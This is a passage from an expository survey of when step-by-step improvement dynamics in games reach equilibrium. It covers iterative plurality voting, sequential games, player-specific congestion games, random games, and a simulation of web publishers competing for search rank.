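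The bound is loose. In one two-by-two game that Candogan and colleagues present, the nearest potential game is at distance 2, so the theorem guarantees an epsilon-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 8$. Every profile already meets that guarantee, because no player can gain more than 8 from any profile, but better responses lead to the game's unique equilibrium. For traffic, the factor $h$ makes the bound even looser. With thirty drivers and two routes, a discrepancy of one second in the drivers' incentives gives a bound of $2^{30}$ seconds, or about 34 years. In *Robustness of Dynamics in Games*, Arefizadeh, Etesami and colleagues (2023) report a tighter description of where best responses end up in near-potential games, comparing the dynamic with a nearby contraction, a rule that always brings any two points closer together.

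## Voting and sequential games: rules about which improvements are allowed

Drivers in an ordinary congestion game reach an equilibrium whichever improvements they make, but voters may keep changing their ballots forever, and players in a sequential game may keep changing their strategies forever. In both cases, a mild rule about which improvements a player may make ensures that the process stops. The rule has to prevent every cycle without stopping play before it reaches an equilibrium.

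### Repeated plurality voting

Under plurality rule, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. In iterative voting, voters see the count and may then change their ballots, one voter at a time, until nobody wants to. Online polls that let people return and edit their answers work this way. Reshef Meir, Maria Polukarov, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Nicholas Jennings began the formal study of iterative voting in 2010. Voters care only about who wins, so a better response is a new ballot that produces a winner the voter prefers.

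*Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example of a cycle with three candidates, A, B and C. Ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. One voter always votes for A. Voter 1 prefers A to B and B to C, while voter 2 prefers C to B and B to A.

| Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | Winner | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | A, on a three-way tie | Voter 2 switches to B, and B wins |
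| B | B | B | Voter 1 switches to C, and A wins on a tie |
| C | B | A, on a three-way tie | Voter 2 switches to C, and C wins |
| C | C | C | Voter 1 switches to B, and A wins on a tie |

The fourth move restores the original ballots. All four moves are best responses, so requiring best responses would not break the cycle. Voter 1's moves are odd, though, because Voter 1 wants A to win and gets that result by switching a vote from A's rival to another candidate rather than to A.

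Meir and colleagues rule out such moves by requiring direct replies, in which the voter switches to the candidate who then wins. Under this rule, voter 1 in the second row would have to vote for A. That gives A two votes, so voter 2 cannot change the result alone and play stops.

If a voter can make a candidate win by changing their ballot, they can also do so by voting for that candidate. A voter who can improve therefore always has a direct reply that is just as good, so play under this rule can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium.

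With $n$ voters, $m$ candidates and a fixed order for breaking ties, every sequence of direct replies ends within $m^2n^2$ moves, whatever the starting ballots and the order of movers. To see why, suppose the current winner has 10 votes and a voter leaves a losing candidate, X, for Y, who then wins. X now has at most 9 votes, while Y and the previous winner both have at least 10. If another voter moved a vote from one of those two to X, the other would still beat X, if necessary on the tie-break. After any later direct replies, some candidate would still beat X in this way, so X can never win again and no direct reply ever goes to X.

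Each candidate whom a voter abandons in this way can lose at most $n$ more votes, so there are at most $mn$ such moves. The only other kind of direct reply moves a vote from the current winner to a candidate the voter likes better. A voter can do that at most $m-1$ times in a row before running out of better candidates. If everyone starts by voting for their favourite, moves of this kind never occur, and the process ends within $mn$ moves.

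Other versions of the voting game have weaker guarantees:

| Votes and ties | Starting ballots | Allowed moves | Does play always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, fixed tie-breaking order | Any | Direct replies | Yes |
| Equal votes, fixed tie-breaking order | Truthful | Any better responses | No |
| Equal votes, ties settled by lottery | Truthful | Best responses | Yes |
| Equal votes, ties settled by lottery | Any | Direct replies | No |
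| Unequal votes, fixed tie-breaking order | Truthful | Direct replies | No |

The proof above requires a single ranking of the candidates that settles every tie. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) describes the 2010 result too broadly, as covering deterministic tie-breaking. Omer Lev and Jeffrey Rosenschein built a deterministic tie-breaking rule under which even two voters who start by voting truthfully and make best responses can cycle.

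When voters hold unequal numbers of votes, their moves can cycle, because one move can shift several votes at once. In an example from Meir and colleagues, three voters hold 1, 2 and 3 votes, and candidates A to D begin with 0, 1, 2 and 3 votes from people who never change. Truthful ballots produce a four-way tie, which A wins. The voters then make six direct replies, each the best move available to that voter at the time. The winner changes to D, C, B, C, B and finally back to A, with the original ballots restored.

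When a lottery settles ties, voters compare average utilities. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 each get utility 7 from their favourites, A, B and C respectively, and utility 4 from a compromise, X.

| | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 initially vote for A, B and X, respectively. The three-way lottery is worth 11/3 to voter 2, who can get 4 by switching to X. Once X is winning, voter 3 switches to C, because a lottery among A, C and X is worth 14/3 to voter 3. That lottery is worth only 11/3 to voter 1, who therefore switches to X. The pattern repeats, and after six moves in total the ballots are again A, B and X.

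At every step in this cycle the mover has only one better response, so a rule about which improvement to choose would not help, but a different order of movers would. If voter 3 had moved first, from X to C, all three voters would be backing their favourites and none could gain by switching. Meir and colleagues prove that in every game with equal votes and a lottery, some sequence of direct replies leads from any ballots to an equilibrium, though voters may not follow that sequence.

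All of these results assume that voters move one at a time. In *Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026), all voters revise their ballots at once after each poll. Because one ballot rarely decides an election, each voter imagines that every other voter has a tiny chance of changing their mind, and votes where their own ballot is most likely to matter. If voters start truthfully and the second-placed candidate leads the third by at least four votes, then after one revision every voter backs whichever of the top two they prefer, and nobody moves again. Voters can cycle when the poll is closer. With 21 voters and three candidates, for example, truthful ballots can lead to a cycle in which the poll repeats every three rounds and the individual ballots every six.

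### Games played in sequence

In a game with perfect information, players move in turn and see every earlier move, as in chess. A player's strategy includes a choice for every point where that player might have to move, even points that play never reaches. The choices at unreached points allow a sequence of improvements to cycle.

Milchtaich gives an example with two players. Player 1 goes left or right. Player 2 chooses $a$ or $b$ after left, and $c$ or $d$ after right.

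| Path of play | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Left, $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Left, $b$ | 2 | 1 |
| Right, $c$ | 3 | 2 |
| Right, $d$ | 0 | 3 |

Player 1 starts on the left, and player 2 plans $b$ after left and $c$ after right. The following four best responses form a cycle:

1. Player 1 goes right and gets 3 instead of 2.
2. Player 2 changes the plan to $a$ after left and $d$ after right, and gets 3 instead of 2.
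3. Player 1 goes back to the left and gets 1 instead of 0.
4. Player 2 returns to the original plan and gets 1 instead of 0.

Player 2 changes two choices each time, but only one affects the current payoff. The other is on a branch that play does not reach, and it makes player 2's plan worse for that branch, which player 1 visits next.

Lazy improvement forbids these unnecessary changes. *A Semi-Potential for Finite and Infinite Sequential Games* (Le Roux and Pauly, 2016) defines it as improvement in which a player may change only choices that lie on the path of play after the change. Under this rule, player 2 would switch from $c$ to $d$ at the second step but keep $b$. Player 1 would then go back to the left and get 2. Neither player could improve after that, so play would end after three moves.

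The lazy rule is an example of what the economist Nikolai Kukushkin called a semi-potential, a set of allowed improvements that meets two conditions. The set contains no cycle, and whenever a player can improve by bringing about some outcome, an allowed move brings about the same outcome. The second condition guarantees that play stops only at a true equilibrium. Direct replies meet both conditions in plurality voting with equal votes and a fixed tie-breaking order. Lazy moves meet the second because a change off the path of play does not affect the outcome.

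Le Roux and Pauly prove that lazy moves cannot cycle by tracking, for each player, the total payoff of the options that player rejects. The total covers every point where the player has a choice, including points that play does not reach, and counts each rejected option at the payoff it would give the player under everyone's current plans. When the player makes a lazy improvement, the new outcome leaves the list of rejected outcomes and the old one joins it, so the total falls by exactly the amount the player gains. Other players' lazy moves do not affect the total, because they change nothing inside the branches this player has rejected.

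In the example, player 2 initially rejects $a$, worth 0, and $d$, worth 3, for a total of 3. After the lazy switch to $d$, player 2 rejects $a$ and $c$, worth 0 and 2, for a total of 2. After the unrestricted switch, player 2 rejects $b$ and $c$, worth 1 and 2, so the total stays at 3 and nothing prevents player 2 from switching back later.

Since the total can take only finitely many values, each player makes finitely many lazy improvements. If the game has $l$ possible endings and no player distinguishes more than $h$ levels of payoff, the process takes at most $(h-1)(l-1)$ moves, which is nine in the example. Each player has a separate total, so a player with consistent preferences eventually stops even if others keep changing their plans erratically, as long as their changes are also lazy.

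Le Roux and Pauly show that players restricted to lazy improvements cannot reach some equilibria that they could reach through unrestricted ones. Cycles can also return if several players make lazy moves at the same time. This restriction is unnecessary if each player has only one decision point in the whole game, because a player has no unused choices to change alongside the useful one. Kukushkin proved in 1999 that better responses always end in such games.

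### Games in which some path reaches equilibrium

Games with perfect information are weakly acyclic, meaning that from every profile, some improvement path leads to an equilibrium. Milchtaich shows that for finite games, weak acyclicity is equivalent to two other properties.

One is a weak potential, a function of the profile that must rise for at least one better response from every profile that is not an equilibrium. An ordinary potential must rise for every better response. The other is a priority rule without cycles. Such a rule may forbid some of the better responses at a profile, but never all of them.

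In a weakly acyclic game, let $D(x)$ be the number of moves in the shortest improvement path from $x$ to an equilibrium. At any profile that is not an equilibrium, the first move on a shortest path reduces $D$ by 1, so $-D$ is a weak potential. A priority rule that allows only moves that reduce $D$ therefore leaves at least one move available at every such profile, and play cannot cycle because every move lowers $D$. Conversely, if a priority rule has no cycles, following it from any profile must lead to an equilibrium, so the game is weakly acyclic.

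Road traffic provides an example once drivers differ in how much congestion bothers them. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, studies games in which each player chooses one resource and likes it less, or at least no more, as others join, but each player has their own payoff function. Suppose two drivers choose among three roads, with these costs in minutes:

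| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 10 alone, 40 shared | 20 | 30 |
| Driver 2 | 20 | 10 alone, 40 shared | 30 |

Write $(3,2)$ for driver 1 on road 3 and driver 2 on road 2. Then

$$(3,2) \to (2,2) \to (2,3) \to (1,3) \to (1,1) \to (3,1) \to (3,2)$$

is a cycle in which every move saves the mover at least 10 minutes. Rosenthal's potential does not exist here, because the two drivers disagree about what a given load on a road costs.

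The game also has two equilibria, $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, and each of the six profiles in the cycle is one better response away from one of them. At $(3,2)$, for instance, driver 1 could take the empty road 1 instead of joining driver 2. The remaining profile, $(3,3)$, is two better responses away from an equilibrium. The weak potential $-D$ is therefore 0 at the equilibria, $-1$ around the cycle and $-2$ at $(3,3)$.

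Milchtaich proves that every game of this type is weakly acyclic, even if players make only best responses. From any profile with $n$ players and $r$ resources, some best-response path reaches an equilibrium in at most $rn(n+1)/2$ moves. On this path, players start moving one at a time. Once those already moving have settled, the next player makes a best response. This may cause someone to leave the newly crowded resource for another, which may cause someone to leave that one in turn. When this chain ends, a second may begin as players move into the place the new player left. The two chains together take at most $rn$ moves. With only two resources, every improvement path ends, so the moves don't need to be ordered this way.

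### Who moves, and what removing moves can do

A coordinator might be able to choose who moves next but not what that player does. *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Apt and Simon, 2012) calls a rule for choosing the mover a scheduler. It reports that player-specific congestion games reach equilibrium when the scheduler always picks the first player on a fixed list who can improve, and that player makes a best response.

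For some weakly acyclic games, no scheduler is enough. Apt and Simon give this example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

From top left, the row player moves to the bottom, the column player to the centre, and the row player back to the top. The column player can now earn 1 by going either left, which completes a cycle, or right, which reaches an equilibrium. Only one player can improve at each step of the cycle, so the scheduler has no choice to make. A priority rule can still end the cycle by requiring the column player to go right.

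A badly chosen rule can instead prevent convergence. If the column player in this game may never go right, every player who can improve from a profile in the cycle still has an allowed move, but play that starts there never ends. A rule must therefore leave a path to equilibrium, which is a stronger requirement than leaving some move available at every profile.

Removing whole strategies can be even worse, because it can eliminate every equilibrium. In the sequential game above, suppose player 2 may use only two plans: $b$ and $c$, or $a$ and $d$. The game then has only the four profiles in the cycle. Milchtaich points out that this smaller game has no equilibrium, although the full game is weakly acyclic. The lazy rule, by contrast, keeps all four of player 2's plans and forbids only certain switches between them.

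### Why random moves eventually succeed

Players in a weakly acyclic game do not need a coordinator if chance decides who moves and which improvement they make. Suppose that from every profile some improvement path of at most $L$ moves reaches an equilibrium, and that every available better response has probability at least $p$ of being the next move. Whatever has happened so far, the players then have a probability of at least $p^L$ of reaching an equilibrium within the next $L$ moves. The probability that they have still not reached one after $kL$ moves is at most

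$$(1-p^L)^k,$$

which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. They therefore reach an equilibrium with probability 1, and once there they stop.

With two drivers and three roads, $L$ is 2 and no profile offers more than four better responses. If all are equally likely, the drivers have at least a 1 in 16 chance of reaching an equilibrium in any two moves. In larger games the bound can be useless. With $p = 0.1$ and $L = 20$, it guarantees only a chance of $10^{-20}$ in every 20 moves. Play may reach equilibrium much faster than the bound suggests, since there may be many routes to it. In Milchtaich's example of a best-response cycle, the three players keep cycling only if they move in one exact order, and any departure from that order leads to an equilibrium.

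Players who revise simultaneously need inertia, meaning that a player who could improve sometimes stays put. There is then always some chance that only the next player on an improvement path moves, and that this player makes the move the path requires. Each step of the path therefore has positive probability, so the argument above still works. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, describe a version in which each player who is not best-responding chooses at random from their better responses and their current action.

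Designers of learning algorithms also use weak acyclicity. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) presents an algorithm for agents that occasionally explore at random, which is guaranteed to converge if the graph of the agents' best responses is weakly acyclic. Without weak acyclicity, there is at least one starting profile from which one-at-a-time improvement can never reach equilibrium, whichever improvements the players make.

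### Letting dissatisfied players try anything

Yongacoglu and colleagues give an example of a game in which luck cannot help:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The top-left cell is the only pure equilibrium and by far the best outcome for both players. But if play starts in one of the four lower-right cells, better responses only cycle among those four. To leave the cycle, one player would have to accept a payoff of 0 for a while.

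On a satisficing path, a player who is already best-responding must keep the same strategy, while a player who is not may switch to any strategy, including a worse one. Several players may switch at once. At middle centre, the row player is best-responding and stays. The column player is not best-responding and may move left, which cuts their payoff from 1 to 0. The row player can then move to the top while the column player stays on the left, and both get 9.

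If a satisficing path leads from every profile of a finite game to a pure equilibrium, random experimentation by dissatisfied players reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1, for the same reason as before. Yongacoglu and colleagues also show that some games have a pure equilibrium but no satisficing path to it from certain profiles.

Mixed strategies remove this obstacle. In *Paths to Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues (2024) prove that in every finite game with $n$ players, a satisficing path of at most $n$ moves leads from any profile of mixed strategies to a Nash equilibrium.

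The path works by first making more players dissatisfied. In matching pennies, suppose both players show heads. The row player is winning and must stay. The column player could win by showing tails, but instead shows heads with probability 1/4. This is still not a best response, so the column player remains free to move. The row player now loses three times out of four, so is also free to move. Both then switch to showing heads half the time, which is the equilibrium.

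With more players, the proof repeats the first step as long as the dissatisfied players can change their strategies so that they all stay dissatisfied and at least one other player becomes dissatisfied. If everyone becomes dissatisfied, they can all jump to an equilibrium together. Otherwise, once no such change exists, the proof keeps the satisfied players' strategies fixed and moves the others to an equilibrium of the game among themselves. The satisfied players are still best-responding after this move, so the result is an equilibrium of the whole game.

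This theorem does not give players a method for reaching equilibrium. Someone who knows the whole game chooses every move on the path, and the final jump requires computing an equilibrium, which can take prohibitively long. Random experimentation can lead players to equilibrium when they have finitely many pure strategies, but it fails here because a player who draws a probability at random between 0 and 1 has no chance of hitting exactly one half.

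More strategy profiles qualify as approximate equilibria than as exact ones. But if players within $\varepsilon$ of a best response count as satisfied, they must keep their strategies, which removes some of the freedom that the proof relies on. This is not an obstacle with two players, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young used the idea in 2006 to design a learning rule that approximates equilibrium in two-player games. For three or more players, Yongacoglu and colleagues leave open whether a path to an approximate equilibrium always exists under this restriction.

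## Randomly drawn games: how often improvement succeeds

Congestion games have a potential, and in voting and sequential games a mild rule prevents cycles. Most finite games have no such structure. Researchers study step-by-step improvement in a typical game by drawing the payoffs at random and calculating how often play reaches a pure Nash equilibrium.

In the standard model, each player's payoff at each profile is an independent draw from a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The payoffs stay fixed while the players move. The choice of distribution does not matter, because better and best responses depend only on how a player ranks the payoffs. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, point out that every pattern of best responses is equally likely under this model. A probability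 in the model is therefore also a share of all games of a given size.

### How often a pure equilibrium exists

Suppose $n$ players have $m$ actions each. At any given profile, each player plays a best response with probability $1/m$, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability $1/m^n$. There are $m^n$ profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, however large the game is.

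With two players and two actions each, there are 16 equally likely patterns of best responses. Twelve have one pure equilibrium, two have two (as in the coordination game), and two have none (as in matching pennies). So a pure equilibrium exists in 14 of the 16 patterns, or 87.5%.

The share is lower in large games. If $N$ profiles each had an independent chance of $1/N$ of being an equilibrium, the probability of having none would be $(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e$, or about 37%. The chances are not quite independent, since two profiles that differ in only one player's action cannot both be equilibria. Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini proved in 2000 that, despite this dependence, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players grows, or as the number of actions grows for at least two players. About 37% of large games therefore have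 none, 37% have one and 18% have two. The share with at least one is $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, and no dynamic can reach a pure equilibrium more often than that.

### Why best response gets stuck with two players

Let two players with $m$ actions each take turns making best responses. A player's reply depends only on the opponent's current action. When a player faces an action for the first time, the best reply is equally likely to be any of the player's $m$ actions, and one of three things happens:

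- The best reply is the action the player is already using. Both players are then best-responding, and play stops at an equilibrium. This has probability $1/m$.
- The best reply is an action the player used earlier. The opponent has already answered that action and will answer it the same way again, so play goes round a loop forever.
- The best reply is an action the player has not used before, and play continues.

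After $t$ steps, each player has used about $t/2$ actions, so the next step ends the search in one of the first two ways with probability of about $t/(2m)$. Over $T$ steps these probabilities add up to about $T^2/(4m)$, which reaches 1 when $T$ is about $2\sqrt m$. The same arithmetic explains why two people in a group of only 23 probably share a birthday. Heinrich and colleagues prove that the probability of avoiding a repeat for $t$ steps is about $e^{-t^2/(4m)}$ in large games, which gives an average of about $\sqrt{\pi m}$ steps. Each step has a $1/m$ chance of hitting an equilibrium, so the probability of ever reaching one is about

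$$\sqrt{\pi m}\cdot\frac1m = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{m}}.$$

Play reaches an equilibrium in 18% of games with 100 actions per player and in less than 2% with 10,000, although 63% of these games have an equilibrium. Choosing at random which player moves does not help. A player picked twice in a row stays put the second time, so play visits the same profiles at half the speed.

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, draw a point for each action of each player and an arrow from each action to the opponent's best reply. Every point has one outgoing arrow, so every starting point leads to exactly one loop. An equilibrium is the shortest kind of loop, two actions that are best replies to each other. When each player has $m$ actions, the expected number of loops that use $\ell$ actions of each player is about $1/\ell$, and the longest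 loop has length of order $\sqrt m$. Summing $1/\ell$ up to $\sqrt m$ gives an expected total of about $\tfrac12 \log m$ loops. With 10,000 actions per player, a game has about five loops on average, of which one is an equilibrium.

Each equilibrium also attracts fewer starting points than a longer loop does. Heinrich and colleagues show that play is about equally likely to end in a loop of any given short length. Since loops with $\ell$ actions per player are $\ell$ times rarer than equilibria, each must attract about $\ell$ times as many starting points as an equilibrium does.

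Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, calculated that when each player has 30 actions, 36% of games have only cycles, 16% have only equilibria and 48% have both. To test whether cycles also matter when players do not strictly follow best responses, they simulated six learning rules, including reinforcement learning and fictitious play, in 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, from 100 starting points per game. A game's share of cycles, as opposed to equilibria, predicted how often each rule failed to converge, with a weighted $R^2$ above 0.75 for all six. The prediction works for averages over many games but is much less reliable for a single game, because a player who learns gradually may choose a nearly best reply and so leave the cycle.

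### Why better response escapes

Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When “Better” is better than “Best”*, compare this with a less demanding rule, in which a randomly chosen player moves to a randomly chosen better response. They prove that this rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability $1 - 1/e$, up to an error of order $1/m$. In large two-player games, better response thus almost always finds an equilibrium if there is one, while best response almost always fails.

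The reason is that a set of profiles can trap best-responders much more easily than better-responders. It traps best-responders if it contains the single best reply from each of its profiles, rather than every improvement that any player could make, which is what trapping better-responders requires.

Consider the smallest possible trap, a matching-pennies cycle on two rows and two columns of a larger table. Under best response, a large game contains half a trap of this kind on average. Under better response, the two cells in each of the two rows must also be the column player's two best in that row, and the two cells in each column must be the row player's two best in that column. With 100 actions each, a given pair of cells has a 1 in 4,950 chance of being the best two in its row or column, and the trap needs four such coincidences. There are $4950^2$ ways to choose two rows and two columns,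 and one in eight has preferences that run in a cycle. The expected number of traps is therefore

$$\frac{4950^2}{8\cdot 4950^4} = \frac{1}{8 \cdot 4950^2},$$

or about one in every 196 million games. Amiet and colleagues prove that larger traps are also rare in games that have an equilibrium. A player who settles for less than the best reply keeps trying new actions, as the losing player did by choosing the third action in the extended version of matching pennies. The theorem does not limit how long the search takes.

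### Turn order with three or more players

With more than two players, the order of moves can determine whether best response reaches an equilibrium. Suppose two people play matching pennies and a third can stop the game, after which the coins no longer affect the first two players' payoffs. The third player prefers to stop the game when both coins show heads and to let it run otherwise. Two heads with the game stopped is then an equilibrium.

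The game starts running with both coins showing heads, and the players move in a fixed order: row player, column player, third player. The column player always makes the coins differ just before the third player's turn, so the third player never stops the game and the other two cycle forever. If each mover is instead picked at random, the third player will eventually get a turn while both coins show heads, and will stop the game.

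Heinrich and colleagues prove that a fixed cyclic order almost always fails in large random games. Let $q$ be the smallest number of combinations of the other players' actions that any player can face. With $n > 2$ players, the probability that best response in a fixed order reaches a pure equilibrium satisfies

$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt q} \;\le\; P \;\le\; \frac{6n\sqrt{\log q}}{\sqrt q}.$$

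With thirty players and two actions each, $q$ is $2^{29}$ and the upper bound is about 3.5%. The argument resembles the one for two players. If a player faces the same combination of the others' actions again, they give the same reply, and because the order of turns is fixed, everything that followed repeats too. Such a repeat tends to occur after roughly $\sqrt q$ rounds, while each step has only about a $1/q$ chance of reaching an equilibrium.

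When players move in random order, returning to an earlier combination of actions doesn't necessarily start a loop, because a different player may move next. In 2021, Amiet, Collevecchio, Scarsini and Zhong proved that with two actions per player, random-order best response reaches an equilibrium in almost every large game that has one. In *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* (2024), Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong prove a similar result for two-action games with ties and for a broader class of random walks.

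For three or more actions, Heinrich and colleagues had only a conjecture and simulations, with ten batches of 1,000 games for each size. With more than two players, the success rate under random order quickly settled near 63%, which suggests that play found an equilibrium in almost every game that had one. They also tested repeating sequences of turns that were partly drawn at random beforehand. In three-player games, longer random parts made success more likely, but successful runs took more steps.

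### Connected games

Later proofs confirm most of this conjecture by studying which profiles can reach which others. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best-response paths lead from every profile that is not an equilibrium to every equilibrium. This is stronger than weak acyclicity, which requires a path to only one of them. They prove that there are positive constants $c$ and $\delta$ such that, if no player has more than $\delta\sqrt{n/\log n}$ actions, then among games with a pure equilibrium,

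$$\text{share that are connected} \ge 1 - e^{-cn}.$$

When there are many players, a typical profile has many best-response moves leading out of it and many leading into it. Play can get from any of these well-connected profiles to any other. The rest of the proof shows that the unusual profiles, including the equilibria, are almost always linked to this large group.

Nearly all large random games nevertheless contain cycles. If each player has two actions and the actions of all but two players are fixed, the remaining two-by-two game has a one in eight chance of containing a cycle. With ten players, a single pair has 256 such games, one for each combination of the others' actions. The probability that none of them contains a cycle is $(7/8)^{256}$, or about one in $10^{15}$. Potential games are therefore extremely rare among large random games, and improvement usually succeeds because play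 can leave the cycles.

This result limits the practical significance of a well-known theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. The theorem covers rules in which players know only their own preferences and the last profile played. Except in the smallest games, no such rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Their counterexample has a cycle in which only one player can improve at each profile. In a randomly drawn game with thirty players and two actions each, about 30 of the billion profiles have exactly one player who can improve, and these profiles are very unlikely to be next to each other, as the cycle requires.

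Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, study games with a fixed number of players as the number of actions grows. Among games with a pure equilibrium and $n \geq 3$ players, the share that are connected approaches $1-\zeta_n$, where $\zeta_n$ is about 1.3% for three players and 0.002% for four. They also prove that this share approaches 1 as the number of players grows, however many actions each player has.

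The exceptions are games with an equilibrium that only a few profiles can reach. We can see how such an equilibrium arises by tracing best responses backwards from it. Any of the $n$ players could have made the last move. For each possible last mover, an average of about $n-1$ earlier moves lead to the profiles from which that player could have moved, and the same is true at each step further back. The number of paths into the equilibrium therefore grows like a family tree in which each member has $n-1$ children on average, and such a tree can die out by chance. With three players, the tree has three branches, one for each possible last mover. Each branch dies out with probability of about 0.2, and all three do so with probability of about 0.008. With two players, each member has only one child on average, so the tree always dies out eventually, which is why the share of connected games approaches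 zero.

The formulas also show that the conjecture was slightly too strong for a fixed number of players. In about 0.5% of three-player games that have a pure equilibrium and very many actions, every equilibrium is of this hard-to-reach kind, and players who best-respond from a typical starting profile never reach one. A fraction this small would be easy to miss in simulations.

In connected games, convergence is certain under random-order best response and under simultaneous best response with inertia. Johnston and colleagues (2023) note that their result also covers better response with inertia. Neither paper covers how long convergence takes, and in large games it can take far too long to be useful in practice. When best-responders move one at a time, each new profile they visit is an equilibrium with probability at most $1/q$. With thirty players and two actions each, they must visit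 at least 268 million profiles to have an even chance of finding an equilibrium.

### Shared and opposed interests

In the standard model, each player's payoffs are drawn independently of the other players' payoffs. Karelas and colleagues compare this with four other relations between the payoffs of two players with $m$ actions each. In the table, "swapping roles" means that the two players exchange actions.

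| Game | How payoffs are related | Expected pure equilibria | Expected longer cycles, for large $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Unrelated | 1 | About $\tfrac12\log m$ |
| Symmetric | Swapping roles swaps payoffs | $2 - 1/m$ | About $\tfrac34\log m$ |
| Antisymmetric | Swapping roles swaps payoffs and reverses their signs | $1 - 1/m$ | About $\tfrac12\log m$ |
| Zero-sum | One player's gain is the other's loss | Close to 0 | About $\tfrac12\log m$ |
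| Common-interest | Identical | About $m/2$ | 0 |

Even a small amount of common interest makes best response succeed. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2024), in *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, let the second player's payoff equal the first player's with probability $p$ at each profile, independently of the other profiles. Otherwise the two payoffs are unrelated. At a profile with a shared payoff, both players are best-responding if that payoff is the largest of the $2m-1$ in its row and column. The expected number of pure equilibria is therefore

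$$p\,\frac{m^2}{2m-1} + (1-p).$$

With 100 actions each and $p = 0.1$, that is about 5.9 instead of 1.

Mimun and colleagues prove that for any fixed $p$ above zero, best response reaches an equilibrium with probability approaching 1 as the number of actions grows. After the first best response, the new profile has a shared payoff with probability $p$. That payoff is the highest of $m$ draws, so it has about an even chance of also being the other player's best. The chance of hitting an equilibrium is therefore about $p/2$ instead of $1/m$, and it remains of that order at later steps. Play therefore usually finds an equilibrium long before it would start to repeat, which takes roughly $\sqrt m$ steps. If all payoffs are shared, the average number of steps approaches $e - 1$, or about 1.7. The result also holds if $p$ shrinks as the game grows, provided that it shrinks more slowly than any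 power of $1/m$.

Opposed interests make best-response cycles more common. Pangallo and colleagues find that when two players have ten actions each and their payoffs have a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games are free of such cycles.

### Whether real games resemble random ones

Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that real games, such as auctions and traffic on road networks, do not have randomly drawn payoffs, and they use random games as a baseline. They compare this approach to that of the ecologist Robert May, who showed in the 1970s that large ecosystems with random interactions tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists began to ask how they differ from random ones. Similarly, if complicated, competitive games in real life rarely cycle, some difference from random games must explain it.

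The random model is a useful baseline but a poor guide to any particular game. A theorem about almost all games can fail for every congestion game, because congestion games make up a vanishing share of all games. Johnston and colleagues extend their 2023 result to any class that makes up at least a fixed share of the games with a pure equilibrium, but the extension still doesn't cover congestion games. The two-player results also depend heavily on the assumption that payoffs are unrelated. If the two players share even 1% of their payoffs, best response in very large games goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

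In a random game, the payoffs from neighboring actions are also unrelated, so a player who can move only one step at a time learns nothing from each step about which direction to go next. By contrast, a firm that raises its output from 100 to 101 units can expect nearly the same profit, and if profit rises, a further increase will probably help too.

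## Web publishers with a finite set of directions and step sizes

A small edit to a web page usually changes its relevance only slightly. How the search engine turns relevance into rank largely determines whether publishers who keep making such edits ever stop. Madmon and colleagues compare three ranking rules by simulating publishers who can move only in certain directions and by certain distances.

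### The publishers' game

Each of $n$ publishers writes one document, which the model represents as a point in the cube $[0,1]^k$. Search engines use a similar representation, called an embedding, in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. The query $x^*$ is also a point in the cube. Publisher $i$ has an initial document $x_i^0$, which it would publish if rank did not matter. A function $d$ measures the distance between two documents on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulations, $d$ is the squared straight-line distance divided by $k$.

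The utility of publisher $i$ is its chance of ranking first minus a cost for leaving its initial document:

$$u_i(x) = r_i(x) - \lambda\, d(x_i, x_i^0).$$

The ranking rule determines the chances $r_i(x)$, which add up to 1. The weight $\lambda$ measures how much publishers care about their original content. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a rewrite at distance 0.2 from the initial document reduces the publisher's utility by 0.1, so it benefits the publisher only if it raises the chance of ranking first by more than 10 percentage points.

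### The simulation, line by line

The main simulations have two publishers and two dimensions. A publisher can move in eight directions: left, right, up, down and the four diagonals. It can move by any of 11 distances: 1/64, 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1. That makes 88 possible moves.

1. Both publishers start at their initial documents.
2. The program tries every move for each publisher and lists the publishers that could gain more than $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$.
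3. If the list is empty, the run ends and counts as converged.
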